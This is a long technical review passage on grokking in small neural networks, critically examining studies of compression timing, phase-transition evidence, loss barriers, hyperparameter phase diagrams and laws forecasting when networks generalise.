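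A single measurement at the moment of generalisation can therefore mislead. In the addition experiment, two neighbouring norm settings had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at that point. With further training, one levelled off at 42 and the other fell to 12. The networks that levelled off at 42 never quite reached perfect accuracy. A flat curve does not guarantee that the decline has finished either. In a separate experiment without the fixed norm, some networks stayed at a rank of about 22 for a long time after generalising and then dropped to 4.

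That experiment also compared three architectures. One was a transformer with LayerNorm, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, and another was the same transformer without LayerNorm.

| Network | Share of the total fall in rank completed at 90% test accuracy | Rank at that point, relative to the final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 87% | about 1.5 times |
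| Network with one hidden layer | 66% | about 1.5 times |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 25% | about 3.2 times |

Adding LayerNorm, a standard component, thus moved most of the compression from before generalisation to after it. The cause is unknown, but the audit tested one possible explanation, that LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the size of the embeddings. It included a transformer that shared only this property of LayerNorm. That transformer had completed 90% of the fall in complexity by the time it generalised, much like the one without LayerNorm, which rules this explanation out. The comparison used few random seeds and runs of at most 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

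If 75% of the fall in rank can come after generalisation, low-rank embeddings cannot be a precondition for it. The result is weaker evidence against the broader idea that grokking is compression, because effective rank includes directions of the embeddings that the later layers may already ignore. The method of DeMoss and colleagues discards such directions before measuring complexity, since removing them does not change the training loss. A network could therefore reach a short description first and remove its unused directions later.

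The learning coefficient from singular learning theory can likewise move in the opposite direction to simpler measures of the loss surface. Cullen and colleagues also tracked the total curvature of the loss, a common measure of how sharp a minimum is. It rose and fell with the learning coefficient until the networks had generalised, then began to rise while the coefficient kept falling. This can happen if, for example, training changes the loss from w₁² + w₂² to 5w₁². The total curvature rises from 4 to 10, but the coefficient falls from 1 to 1/2 because only one weight still affects the loss.

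Even measures with the same name can give different results. DeMoss and colleagues calculate effective rank from the singular values, while the audit squares them first, which gives the small ones much less influence. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ten of 1 has an effective rank of 6.3 by the first definition and 1.7 by the second.

The audit also reviews other studies, in which the timing varied. Yunis and colleagues found that low-rank weights appear at the same time as the drop in validation loss. Sivasankar found that agreement between the parts of a network on their frequencies reached its final level about 1,700 steps before generalisation on average. Tang and colleagues found that the circular arrangement of the embeddings became detectable about 1,000 steps after test accuracy had risen. These results come from different networks and tasks, and nobody has measured all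 of these quantities in the same run.

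## Experiments that test for a true phase transition

There are four competing accounts of the change from memorising to generalising. A steep accuracy curve from networks of a single size fits all four, but their predictions differ for networks near the threshold and for larger systems.

| Account | Final state as the training fraction rises | Networks near the threshold | In a larger system |
|---|---|---|---|
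| First-order transition | jumps from one state to another | two separate groups | the jump gets sharper and the groups more distinct |
| Continuous transition | changes without a jump, but with a kink | one broad group | fluctuations keep growing |
| Crossover | changes steeply but smoothly | one group | sharpening and fluctuations level off |
| Glassy relaxation | need not change abruptly | depends on how long they have trained | no definite prediction |

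A first-order transition usually also has a barrier between the two states. A network can then stay in the less favoured state for a long time, so its state depends on where it started. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. A glass also depends on its history, because when a liquid cools too fast, its molecules lose their mobility before they can form a crystal. They then move slowly towards equilibrium rather than crossing a single barrier. Slowness alone therefore cannot distinguish a glass from a first-order transition.

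### A continuous transition with an exact solution

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, constructed models in which the test error falls continuously to exactly zero. In the simplest one, each example is a single number x. Positive examples lie above a small value ε, and negative ones lie below −ε. The model has one trainable number, a cut-off b, and assigns every x above b to the positive class.

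Gradient descent moves b exponentially towards the mean x̄ of the training examples. If b starts too high, it first passes the smallest positive training example, x_min, and the training error becomes zero. The test error becomes zero only when b has also passed ε. Without regularisation, the time between these two events is

t = ln[(x_min − x̄)/(ε − x̄)],

where one unit of time corresponds to 1/η training steps. For ε = 0.1, x_min = 0.3 and x̄ = 0.05, the delay is 1.6 units. It rises to 5.3 units at x̄ = 0.099, and if x̄ is above 0.1, b stops before it reaches the gap and the model never generalises perfectly. With only two training examples per class and ε = 0.1, about 20% of training sets allow perfect generalisation.

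Just before the end, the test error is proportional to b − ε, so it falls in proportion to the remaining time. The critical exponent, the power of the remaining time, is 1. In a second model, the two classes fill balls in D dimensions and the classifier is a plane that gradually rotates into the gap between them. The error is the volume of the cap that the plane cuts off a ball. A cap of height δ has a base radius proportional to √δ, so its volume is proportional to δ × δ^((D−1)/2), which gives an exponent of (D + 1)/2. For D = 5 the exponent is 3, and the error falls to an eighth each time the remaining time halves.

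This model also predicts two peaks in the distribution of grokking times, measured here from zero training error to zero test error. The weight along the line between the two classes settles quickly, while the other weights fade slowly. If those other weights happen to start small, the plane reaches the gap during the fast stage; otherwise, it does so during the slow one. Two peaks in grokking times are therefore not evidence of two coexisting phases.

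To test the predictions, Žunkovič and Ilievski used rule 30, a cellular automaton in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A fixed random transformation turned each cell and its surroundings into a vector, and only a linear classifier was trained. For three such transformations, the measured exponents were 0.85, 0.75 and 0.84, well below the 2.0 to 2.4 that the plain formula gives for the data's effective dimensions of 3.0, 3.8 and 3.0. A corrected formula allows for examples that crowd together at the edge of their class. The amount of crowding needed to match the measured exponents was close to the measured amount in two of the three cases, but all the values lie outside the range that the formula's derivation covers. As predicted, the grokking times had two peaks in most cases.

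The type of transition also depended on the features. When the transformation preserved exactly the information about the neighbouring cells, the average error fell by 1/4 in a single jump instead of continuously. When the whole network was trainable, the exponent was about 2.5 without regularisation and between 0.7 and 0.9 with it, so it is not a universal constant of grokking.

The critical point in these models is a moment during training. The error reaches exactly zero because there is a gap between the classes and the parameters move smoothly past its edge, which can happen in a model with a single parameter. This describes precisely how a run ends, but whether the final state changes abruptly with the amount of data is a separate question.

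### Enlarging the task

Bi and colleagues addressed that second question in March 2026 by training the same two-layer transformer, with a width of 128, on modular addition with increasingly large moduli p. Each run lasted up to 40,000 steps. A broad sweep covered 13 primes, ten training fractions and 50 random seeds, for a total of 6,500 networks trained on addition. A denser sweep near the suspected threshold used six primes up to 397, 11 training fractions and 50 seeds. The 50 networks at each setting shared a training set, so they differed only in their starting weights and the randomness of training.

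Their order parameter describes the network's internal values, not its accuracy. They gave each network pairs it had not trained on, recorded the last hidden layer and calculated how much these values varied in each of 128 independent directions. The order parameter is

m = ln(variance in the five strongest directions / variance in all the others).

The value of m is 0 when the five strongest directions contain half of the variance and 2.2 when they contain 90%. A network that uses a few waves for the circular rule should have a high m. Bi and colleagues described the final state by averaging m over the last 40 measurements of each run, which cover about 1,000 steps.

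They then compared the 50 networks at each setting with a version of the Binder cumulant, a standard tool for locating phase transitions:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²).

The brackets denote averages over the networks. The cumulant U measures the shape of the distribution of m and doesn't change if every m is multiplied by the same factor. U is 2/3 if all the networks have the same non-zero m, and 0 if m follows a bell curve around zero. Away from a transition, enlarging the system moves U towards the value typical of one phase or the other. At the critical setting, the distribution has the same shape at every size, so the curves of U for different sizes cross there. In a crossover, the curves need not all cross at the same point.

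| | Broad sweep | Dense sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Crossing of the Binder curves | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference against a smooth crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |
| Two groups among the seeds | not reported | none found |

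The change in m became steeper as p grew, and the crossings did not drift significantly with size. Their location is less precise than three decimal places imply, because the nearest training fractions in the broad sweep were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, and the crossing was interpolated between them. Bi and colleagues also kept only the main cluster of crossings, and their original analysis of the same sweep gives 0.411. They found crossings at about 0.465 for subtraction and 0.431 for multiplication.

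The case against a crossover rests on how fluctuations in m between seeds grow with the prime p. For each prime, Bi and colleagues found the peak of this variation across training fractions. They then fitted the peaks with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a curve that levels off. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) combines a measure of fit with a penalty for adjustable constants, and lower values are better. Both curves have two constants, so the difference in AIC depends only on the fit. With one peak per prime, an AIC difference of 11.4 means that the levelling curve has about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law. For the six primes of the dense sweep, the difference is 16.8, which means about 16 times the squared error.

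This is strong evidence against that curve, which has the form 1 − e^(−bp) and bends downwards from the start. It therefore fits worse than a power law whenever the peak grows faster than p over the tested range, even if the peak would level off later. The primes span less than a factor of eight, and Bi and colleagues say that they did not test every possible crossover. Their attempts to extract critical exponents failed, with estimates of one exponent ranging from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on the pair of sizes.

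### First-order or continuous

In the broad sweep, the lowest value of U extrapolates to about zero, which slightly favours a continuous transition. In the dense sweep, U became negative for the two largest primes, and its minimum extrapolates to −0.67 at infinite p. A minimum that deepens with system size is a typical sign of a first-order transition.

A simple mixture shows why. Suppose that a share q of the networks has the same high m and all the others have m = 0. Then

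U = 1 − 1/(3q).

U is still positive, at 0.33, when half the networks are in each group. It becomes negative when fewer than a third are in the high group, and reaches −0.67 when a fifth are.

Such a mixture should produce two peaks in the distribution of m, but Bi and colleagues found only one, even for p = 307 and p = 397. However, one of their two checks requires groups of balanced size, and this mixture gives a negative U only when the groups are unbalanced. The other check smooths the distribution with a standard rule that can blur nearby peaks, and with 50 seeds the smaller group would have only about ten members. Even without a second group, a few extreme networks could make U negative. Adding a constant to every m also changes U, so the position of zero matters. Using the three strongest directions instead of five hardly affected the results, but using ten weakened them.

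Bi and colleagues conclude that the order of the transition is unresolved, and their data do not support a stronger statement.

### Why the threshold stays near 0.4

The counting bound from the embedding theory falls from about 8% at p = 53 to 1% at p = 397. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold near 0.4 at every size, so missing information cannot explain the threshold.

The step limit may explain part of the difference. Each step used 512 examples, so a run of 40,000 steps processes about 20 million. At a training fraction of 0.4, that is about 18,000 passes through the training set for p = 53 but only 325 for p = 397. Networks with a large p might therefore need a larger share of the table to generalise before the limit, which could cancel the benefit of having more pairs. The runs last 20 times the weight-decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), which is 2,000 steps. But generalisation takes longer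 with less data, so the limit may still cut off some runs. Near the limit, some seeds will have generalised and others will not, which alone would make m vary between seeds.

Results at p = 113 support the same conclusion, because one of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised from only 12% of the pairs after much longer training. The value of 0.4 is therefore not a property of modular addition itself. Bi and colleagues also made a separate map at p = 113 and found that the boundary of the grokking region moved with the strength of weight decay. The efficiency theory predicts that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, but a boundary set by training time should.

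Another complication is that the network's fixed width of 128 can give every number its own independent direction only up to p = 127, and all six primes in the dense sweep are larger. Bi and colleagues expect the network's capacity to become a limit if p grows far beyond their range. Repeating the sweep with longer runs would show whether the crossing stays at 0.4 or moves down.

### Looking for a barrier

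If the transition is first-order, something should hold the network in the memorising state. *How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that a narrow passage connects a memorising region to a wide region around the general rule. Training moves the network at random among the weight settings with zero training loss, and the network must get through the passage to generalise. Each additional training example rules out part of the memorising region. If every example removes 1% of the remaining volume, about 70 examples halve it, and the network leaves in half the time if the passage's width stays constant. Grokking time would therefore rise exponentially as the training set shrinks, as Power and colleagues observed, and stay finite for any amount of data.

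Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for such a passage in a one-layer transformer with p = 67, trained on half of the pairs. They measured the entropy of each combination of training loss and test accuracy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that produce that combination. Their algorithm changes the weights step by step, and each time it visits a combination, it lowers the probability of returning there. Once it visits all combinations equally often, the accumulated adjustments give the entropy. For addition, this took 60 million updates, or roughly 6,000 GPU hours.

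At low training loss, the entropy did not dip between poor and perfect test accuracy, and the training loss did not have to rise to get from one to the other. The equilibrium state is the accuracy with the highest entropy at a given training loss. For both learnable tasks, addition and x² + y, it generalised much better than networks did during ordinary training, and it changed continuously with the training loss. For x³ + xy² + y, which the network could not learn, the equilibrium state did not generalise.

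Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking resembles the relaxation of a glass rather than a first-order transition. In their account, fast optimisation acts like rapid cooling. It brings the network to a low training loss before the weights reach equilibrium, and the small gradients that remain move the weights slowly.

The measurement is good evidence against a bottleneck in this network's training loss, but it does not refute first-order transitions in general. The sampled loss leaves out weight decay, which was used to train the networks that grokked. Reflecting walls kept the weights within a range, but large weights inside that range were not penalised, so the measurement would miss any barrier that the weight penalty creates. The entropy of each combination also covers all the weight settings that produce it, so it does not show whether the memorising and generalising settings are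 connected.

The continuous equilibrium curve is even weaker evidence. Training loss corresponds to energy here, and the average density of boiling water also changes continuously as the water absorbs energy, because the share of vapour rises steadily. In the mixed phase that Rubin and colleagues describe, the share of aligned neurons also changes gradually. The curve covers only one modulus, so it can't show whether the change would be steeper in a larger system. Zhang and colleagues concede that their disagreement with Rubin and colleagues may come from the different networks and data.

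### How good the glass comparison is

If grokking comes from falling out of equilibrium, a network that does not grok should stay close to equilibrium throughout training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by holding the weight norm at 30, which largely removed the delay in generalisation. Ordinary training then followed a path just below the equilibrium curve, as predicted. But fixing the norm also excluded the most severely memorising states from the measurement, so it changed the set of possible states as well as the path training took through them.

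They also built an optimiser, WanD, that adds random motion and steers the network away from training losses it has already visited. On modular addition, the network generalised with almost no delay, while its weight norm rose to about 175. It still took about 2,000 steps to generalise, the same as with the standard optimiser, so WanD removed the delay by fitting the training pairs later. On x² + y, a combination of the two optimisers was nearly three times as fast as the standard one. Added noise would help a network cross a barrier or leave a glassy state, so this result fits both explanations.

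*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) objects that the entropy measurements do not describe the training dynamics, and that the slow movement of the weights is an added assumption. The objection is fair, because the entropy map shows where a network would end up if it could explore freely, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the network slows down as glasses do. They suggest that comparison as future work.

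### Networks trapped on purpose

A weight penalty can create a barrier even in a network with no non-linear steps. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner studied networks with three linear layers in June 2026. Suppose that such a network has to learn a feature of strength s₀ and that its three layers contribute equally, each with a weight w. The network then represents the feature with strength s = w³, and its loss is

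½(s − s₀)² + (3λ/2) s^(2/3).

For very small s, the weight penalty rises in proportion to s^(2/3), faster than the error falls. A network that has not learned the feature is therefore in a local minimum for any positive λ and must cross a barrier to start learning it. With two layers, the penalty would be proportional to s, and the barrier would vanish for small λ.

Ersoy and Wiesner trained networks on data with two features of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They first used a weight decay strong enough to suppress the weaker feature, then reduced the decay slightly, to 0.32. The networks then took about 5,500 passes through the data to learn the missing feature. Networks that had been forced to drop both features took more than 10,000 passes, in two stages. The same network learned both features in about ten passes when it started from ordinary random weights. This is a clear case of hysteresis.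 However, the networks that started from random weights did not get stuck, and networks that grok on modular addition also start from random weights.

If random noise drives the escape, its time τ should follow the law for chemical reactions:

ln τ = constant + c B/η,

where B is the number of examples per training step and c is proportional to the height of the barrier. Small batches and large learning rates make training noisier, so they should shorten the escape exponentially. If the barrier multiplies the escape time by e⁵ at one learning rate, it multiplies it by e¹⁰ at half that rate, which is about 150 times as much.

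The measured times fitted this line well, with an R² of 0.991. But the experiment covered only five learning rates, from 0.0005 to 0.005, and kept the batch size at 64, so it did not test the dependence on batch size. A smaller learning rate also slows the weights whether or not there is a barrier, and the fit does not separate this effect from that of a barrier.

The height of the barrier raises further doubts. The slope of the line implies an effective height of 0.15, while Ersoy and Wiesner calculate 0.003 for the lowest path. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. But in their formula, those directions only multiply the escape time by a constant, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

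The calculated height does not match the loss formula either. For s₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.32, the formula gives the following values:

| Strength s | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | trapped state | 0.320 |
| 0.09 | top of the barrier | 0.348 |
| 0.34 | feature learned | 0.340 |

The barrier would then be 0.028 high, about ten times the published value. The trapped state would also have the lower loss, so the networks would have escaped from the favoured state, whereas Ersoy and Wiesner describe them escaping towards it.

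One of their experiments looks more like grokking. The test error of a trapped network trained on only 25 examples stayed high for about 1,500 passes, then fell sharply. But the training error fell at the same time, because a linear network cannot memorise these noisy data. The stated batch size is 64, so each step would normally use all 25 examples, leaving no sampling noise to drive an escape.

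### Where the barrier results conflict

Ersoy and Wiesner find a barrier in linear networks, which comes from the weight penalty. Zhang and colleagues find no barrier, but they left the penalty out of their entropy measurement. Repeating their sampling with the penalty included would allow a decisive comparison.

The two explanations do conflict over noise. Zhang and colleagues trained their ordinary networks on the full training set at every step, and the networks still grokked, so escape driven by the random choice of examples cannot explain their delay. Such escape also does not explain why grokking times in the sweeps of Pracher and colleagues grew in proportion to 1/η rather than exponentially.

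*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) compared networks disturbed during the plateau with undisturbed copies. The test-loss barrier between each pair shrank towards zero. Because both networks in a pair came from the same run, this does not show whether a barrier separates memorising solutions from general ones.

The best evidence of hysteresis on modular addition comes from the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues. Networks that had already learned the rule needed only about half as much data for similar accuracy as networks trained from random weights. A first-order transition would produce such a gap, but so would slow relaxation if the networks had not finished training. Training both groups for longer could distinguish these explanations, because a gap caused only by slow relaxation should close steadily, while a high barrier should keep it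 open.

### Dimensional and renormalisation-group claims

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (April 2026) also varies network size, but it measures avalanches in the training gradients. The method places a network's weights on an artificial random graph. Any weight whose gradient is among the largest 10% passes part of that gradient to its neighbours, which may then do the same. The largest of these avalanches grows as N^D, where N is the number of weights. Across eight network sizes, D was about 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterwards, compared with 0.99 for random gradients.

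The networks trained on all four possible examples of XOR on two binary inputs, so there was no test set and no delayed generalisation. Training accuracy jumped abruptly, but this is not grokking. The paper cites a companion study for the same pattern in a transformer trained on addition modulo 59. Even there, a smooth rise from 0.90 to 1.20 would show that gradients become more strongly correlated, not that the network's final state has a singularity.

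Chen and colleagues apply renormalisation to trained networks and treat the training epoch as the temperature, so their theory concerns a change during training. Their order parameter, the total squared weight norm, varied most between runs at epoch 118, but they place the critical point at epoch 145, where average test accuracy rose fastest. At a critical point, the norm should vary most at the same epoch that accuracy rises fastest, at least in a large system.

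The close agreement between Chen and colleagues' theoretical and measured exponents is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the fits cover very short ranges. For example, they fit the variance of the norm between epochs 153 and 171, where the distance from the critical point grows only about threefold, from 8 to 26 epochs, and many smooth curves look like a power law over a range that short. The theoretical exponents also satisfy the standard relations between critical exponents automatically, because Chen and colleagues calculate all five from the same two numbers.

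Their comparison across seven moduli is more informative because it does change the size of the system. The relative spread in the time runs took to reach 50% test accuracy shrank roughly as p^(−0.7), so doubling p reduced it by about 40%. But averaging over more examples would also make runs more alike. If a run's timing depended on the average of many independent contributions, its spread would shrink as p^(−0.5) with p contributions and as p^(−1) with p². The measured exponent lies between these two, so the narrowing does not require a phase transition.

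## Hyperparameter sweeps and forecasts of the generalisation time

Liu and colleagues define four learning phases, partly by a limit on training steps, and use them to map how the outcome of training depends on its settings.

### Four outcomes of a training run

The phases depend on when accuracy first exceeds 90% on the training examples and on the validation examples, which the network does not train on.

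| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

The 1,000-step gap is an absolute number, so a run can change phase merely because training slows down. A network that memorises after 50 steps and generalises after 950 is in the comprehension phase. If training is ten times slower, the same network memorises after 500 steps and generalises after 9,500, which counts as grokking.

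Liu and colleagues drew most of their diagrams for the toy model of the embedding theory. For addition with p = 10, they trained on 45 of the 55 pairs, far above the critical fraction of 0.4. With that many training pairs, the data almost always determine the embeddings, so a failure to generalise must come from the training settings. They gave the embeddings and the decoder separate learning rates, each between 0.00001 and 0.01, and applied weight decay only to the decoder.

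A fast decoder can fit the training pairs before slow embeddings become regular, and the network then only memorises. With a very slow decoder and fast embeddings, the network generalises, but training takes a long time. Comprehension requires embeddings that learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

In further diagrams for addition and for permutations of three objects, Liu and colleagues fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. Decoders with high learning rates memorised when weight decay was weak and ended in confusion when it was strong. Grokking always lay between comprehension and memorisation, so they suggest that it results from badly tuned hyperparameters.

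In their transformer for addition modulo 53, a certain amount of weight decay on the decoder made generalisation much faster, but not in the toy model. They suspect the difference comes from the transformer's much larger embeddings. Dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's hidden values at each training step, had an even clearer effect. At a high dropout rate, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and grokking disappeared.

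The scale of the initial weights can also move a run between phases, as it did in the *Omnigrok* experiments. The phases are not limited to arithmetic. By varying the training settings, Liu and colleagues found all four, including grokking, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

### What each theory needs to know

A phase diagram shows which hyperparameter settings lead to late generalisation, but a forecast must also give the number of training steps before generalisation occurs. Only some of the theories derived earlier give this number, and they differ in what an experimenter has to know to calculate it.

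| Account | Prediction | Inputs | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding theory (Liu and colleagues) | about 1/(λ₃η) steps from the start | training pairs, learning rate and spread of the embeddings | yes |
| Equilibrium theory (Rubin and colleagues) | a critical coupling, no time | number of examples, noise, width, input size, weight variances | yes |
| Lazy-to-rich theory (Lyu and colleagues) | time (1/λ) ln α, or (1/(ηλ)) ln α steps, from the start | η, λ and the scale α of the initial weights | yes, but α has a clear meaning only for enlarged initial weights |
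| Spectral theory (Pracher and colleagues) | a multiple of 1/(ηλ) steps after memorisation | η, λ, and the strength of the useful features at the start and at generalisation | η and λ only; the rest comes from fits to finished runs |
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | a critical dataset size, no time | weight norms that the memorising and general circuits need | no; it takes trained networks to measure them |

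Large sweeps suggest that the training data, the learning rate and weight decay all affect the generalisation time, but none of the three formulas for that time includes all of them. The embedding theory's formula includes the data through λ₃ but leaves out weight decay. The other two include weight decay but do not explicitly include the number of training examples.

### A law fitted to 384 configurations

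*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* fits the grokking time directly to the training settings. The sweep trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. It combined three widths, four training fractions, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, with one run of up to 150,000 steps for each of the 384 combinations. Training diverged in 28 runs, and 297 of the other 356 generalised. For those 297, the number of steps from the start until test accuracy exceeded 95% approximately followed

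T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width and D the training fraction. The fit explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T.

| Setting | Tested range | Exponent | Doubling it divides T by | Going from lowest to highest divides T by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width H | 128 to 512 | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Training fraction D | 0.3 to 0.97 | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 4.1 | 11 |
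| Learning rate η | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 to 3 | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

Kataria's *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking* reports the same sweep, with the same number of configurations, the same four exponents and the same R². Both papers have the same author, so the second is not an independent confirmation of the first.

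The study concludes that the amount of data matters most, and doubling it does have the largest effect on the grokking time. Over the tested ranges, however, weight decay changes the time almost as much and has a stronger rank correlation with it, −0.52 compared with −0.41 for the training fraction. Width has little effect on the number of steps, but each step of a wider network takes more computation, so doubling the width multiplies the total computation by about 3.3.

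The power law probably fails for smaller training sets. It implies that cutting the training fraction from 30% to 25% makes generalisation take about 1.5 times as long, but Power and colleagues found that a transformer trained on permutations took five to eight times as long after the same cut. The smallest fraction in the sweep was 30%, so the fit can't show whether the generalisation time diverges at a critical fraction.

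### Why doubling weight decay does not halve the time

A grokking time proportional to 1/(ηλ) would halve when λ doubles, but the fitted law divides it by only 1.6. Much of the difference may come from counting the time from the start of training, which includes memorisation. If a network takes 500 steps to memorise and another 500 to generalise, doubling λ can halve only the second part, so the total falls from 1,000 to 750 steps, a factor of 1.3. In the sweep, some networks generalised only 100 steps after memorising, so memorisation must have taken much of the total time in some runs.

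Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001. When they raised λ from 0.1 to 1, the average time to generalisation, counted from the start of training, fell from 12,700 to 2,100 steps, a factor of six. The delay after memorisation, calculated from their published averages, fell from about 12,100 to 990 steps, a factor of twelve. The same runs therefore give an exponent for λ of −0.8 when time is counted from the start of training and −1.1 when it is counted from memorisation.

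The step limit also makes the fitted law too flat, so it underestimates how much weak weight decay delays generalisation. The fit leaves out every run that did not generalise within the limit, and runs with weak weight decay are the most likely to be left out.

A single exponent also leaves out interactions between the settings. Adding interaction terms to the fit in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* raises R² to 0.82. The fitted signs mean that a larger training set weakens the effects of both weight decay and the learning rate, while a wider network weakens the effect of the learning rate and strengthens that of weight decay. The paper's text reverses both width interactions and the interaction between training set size and learning rate.

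If only the product ηλ mattered, the learning rate and weight decay would have equal exponents. In the sweep, these exponents differ by about two standard errors, which is not conclusive. In the experiments of Truong and colleagues, lowering η from 0.002 to 0.0001 raised the average grokking time from 840 to about 100,000 steps, a factor of 119 for a 20-fold change, or an exponent of −1.6. They report that a straight line in 1/η fits these times with an R² of 0.92, but the line gives a negative grokking time at the two highest learning rates. Proportionality to 1/(ηλ) held well in the grids of Pracher and colleagues, so whether it holds seems to depend on the network and the range of settings.

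### Where the boundary lies

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* also proposes a critical weight decay of about 1, below which networks stay in the memorising state however long they train. Its own runs contradict this. At least 105 of the 297 networks that generalised had a weight decay below 1, since only 192 of the 384 configurations had a weight decay of 1 or more. The boundary more likely separates networks that generalised within 150,000 steps from those that needed longer.

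At λ = 0.01, the weak end of Truong and colleagues' sweep, none of the networks generalised within 15,000 steps. They conclude that weight decay was too weak to create a difference in norm between memorising and generalising. But with a learning rate of η = 0.001, weight decay acts on a time scale of 1/(ηλ) = 100,000 steps, so the runs stopped long before it could have had its full effect.

Only three of their ten networks generalised at λ = 2 and none at λ = 5, whereas nearly all the networks in the larger sweep generalised at λ = 1 and 3. The spectral theory predicts an upper limit on λ, but this limit evidently depends on the architecture and other settings.

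### Forecasts from the settings alone

Kataria says that the fitted law can predict, before training begins and without pilot runs, when a network will generalise. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* tests this by repeatedly leaving out all runs with one value of a setting, such as the largest width, and predicting their times from a fit to the rest. Depending on the setting, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one in ten was off by more than a factor of 2.5 to 3.4.

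This is accurate enough to be useful for planning a run. Leaving out a whole value is also a harder test than leaving out random runs, but the omitted runs came from the same two tasks and the same kind of network. The law applies only to networks that generalise, so it does not predict which ones will.

Variation between random seeds limits any forecast of this kind. In the study's ten configurations with five seeds each, the standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of the average. The text gives a maximum of 18%, but the table includes a configuration with 68%, in which one of the five networks never generalised. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* reports a much wider spread in a transformer without normalisation, where some seeds generalised after about 1,000 steps and others after more than 100,000 at the same norm setting. Because the training settings are identical in such cases,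 only measurements from the run itself could distinguish the seeds.

### The norm-separation delay law

Truong and colleagues base their forecast on one such measurement, the weight norm at memorisation. In their theory, the delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink the memorising weights to the size of the general solution. If V is the squared weight norm, then

T_grok − T_mem ≈ (1/γ) ln(V_mem/V_post),

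where T_mem is the time of memorisation, V_post is the value of V after generalisation, and γ is the rate at which V shrinks. The theory fixes the delay only up to a constant factor, which the forecast sets to 1. Truong and colleagues use γ = ηλ for plain gradient descent. For AdamW, the optimiser in most of their experiments, they measured γ ≈ 0.0014 at ηλ = 0.001.

They tested the law in 293 runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. With p = 127 and ηλ = 0.001, V fell by a factor of 7.5. The formula then gives

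ln 7.5 / 0.001 ≈ 2,015 steps,

or about 1,400 with the measured rate. The networks actually took 585 steps on average.

Part of the discrepancy comes from a factor of two in the theory. On its own, weight decay multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)² at each step, which shrinks it at a rate of about 2ηλ, or 0.002. The measured rate of 0.0014 is slower than this, although Truong and colleagues describe it as faster than weight decay alone and credit AdamW with the acceleration. Their predicted times for different moduli correspond to a rate of 0.002, although they say they used the measured rate.

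Across 49 addition runs with seven moduli, the delay predicted from the norm ratio correlated strongly with the observed delay (r = 0.91). But between p = 53 and p = 127, the average observed delay fell by a factor of 3.6, while the predicted delay fell by a factor of only 1.7.

At p = 97, the delay for multiplication was about 3.5 times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to multiplication's larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio is only about 1.2 times as large, so the formula explains little of the difference.

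### How well the delay law forecasts

Truong and colleagues propose measuring V when the network has memorised its training set and tracking it for another 100 steps. An exponential curve fitted to these values gives the rate γ and the level at which V should settle. The experimenter then trains for 1.5 times the predicted delay before giving up.

The reported mean error was 34.6% over 60 seeds, 50 of them new, and the predicted delay was too long for 57 of the 60. All the runs used the same task, modulus, learning rate and weight decay. The actual delay varied between seeds by only about 19%, so guessing the average delay of earlier runs would probably have given an error of around 15%. For the ten original seeds, the published fits also used the norm from memorisation through to generalisation, which a forecaster would not have.

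The multiplication runs show that, in a different setting, the rule could stop a typical run too early. From the published average norms and rates, the formula predicts a delay of about 2,000 steps for each of the four moduli. The recommended limit would therefore be about 3,000 steps after memorisation, but the average delays ranged from 3,320 to 4,280 steps.

The norm ratio may also add little to a forecast that already uses ηλ. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* tracked the norm across a plateau in 14 runs. In the middle half of these runs, the final norm was between 31% and 54% of the norm at memorisation, so ln(V_mem/V_post) varied by less than a factor of two, whereas ηλ varied by a factor of 900 across the whole sweep.

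### Is a falling norm necessary?

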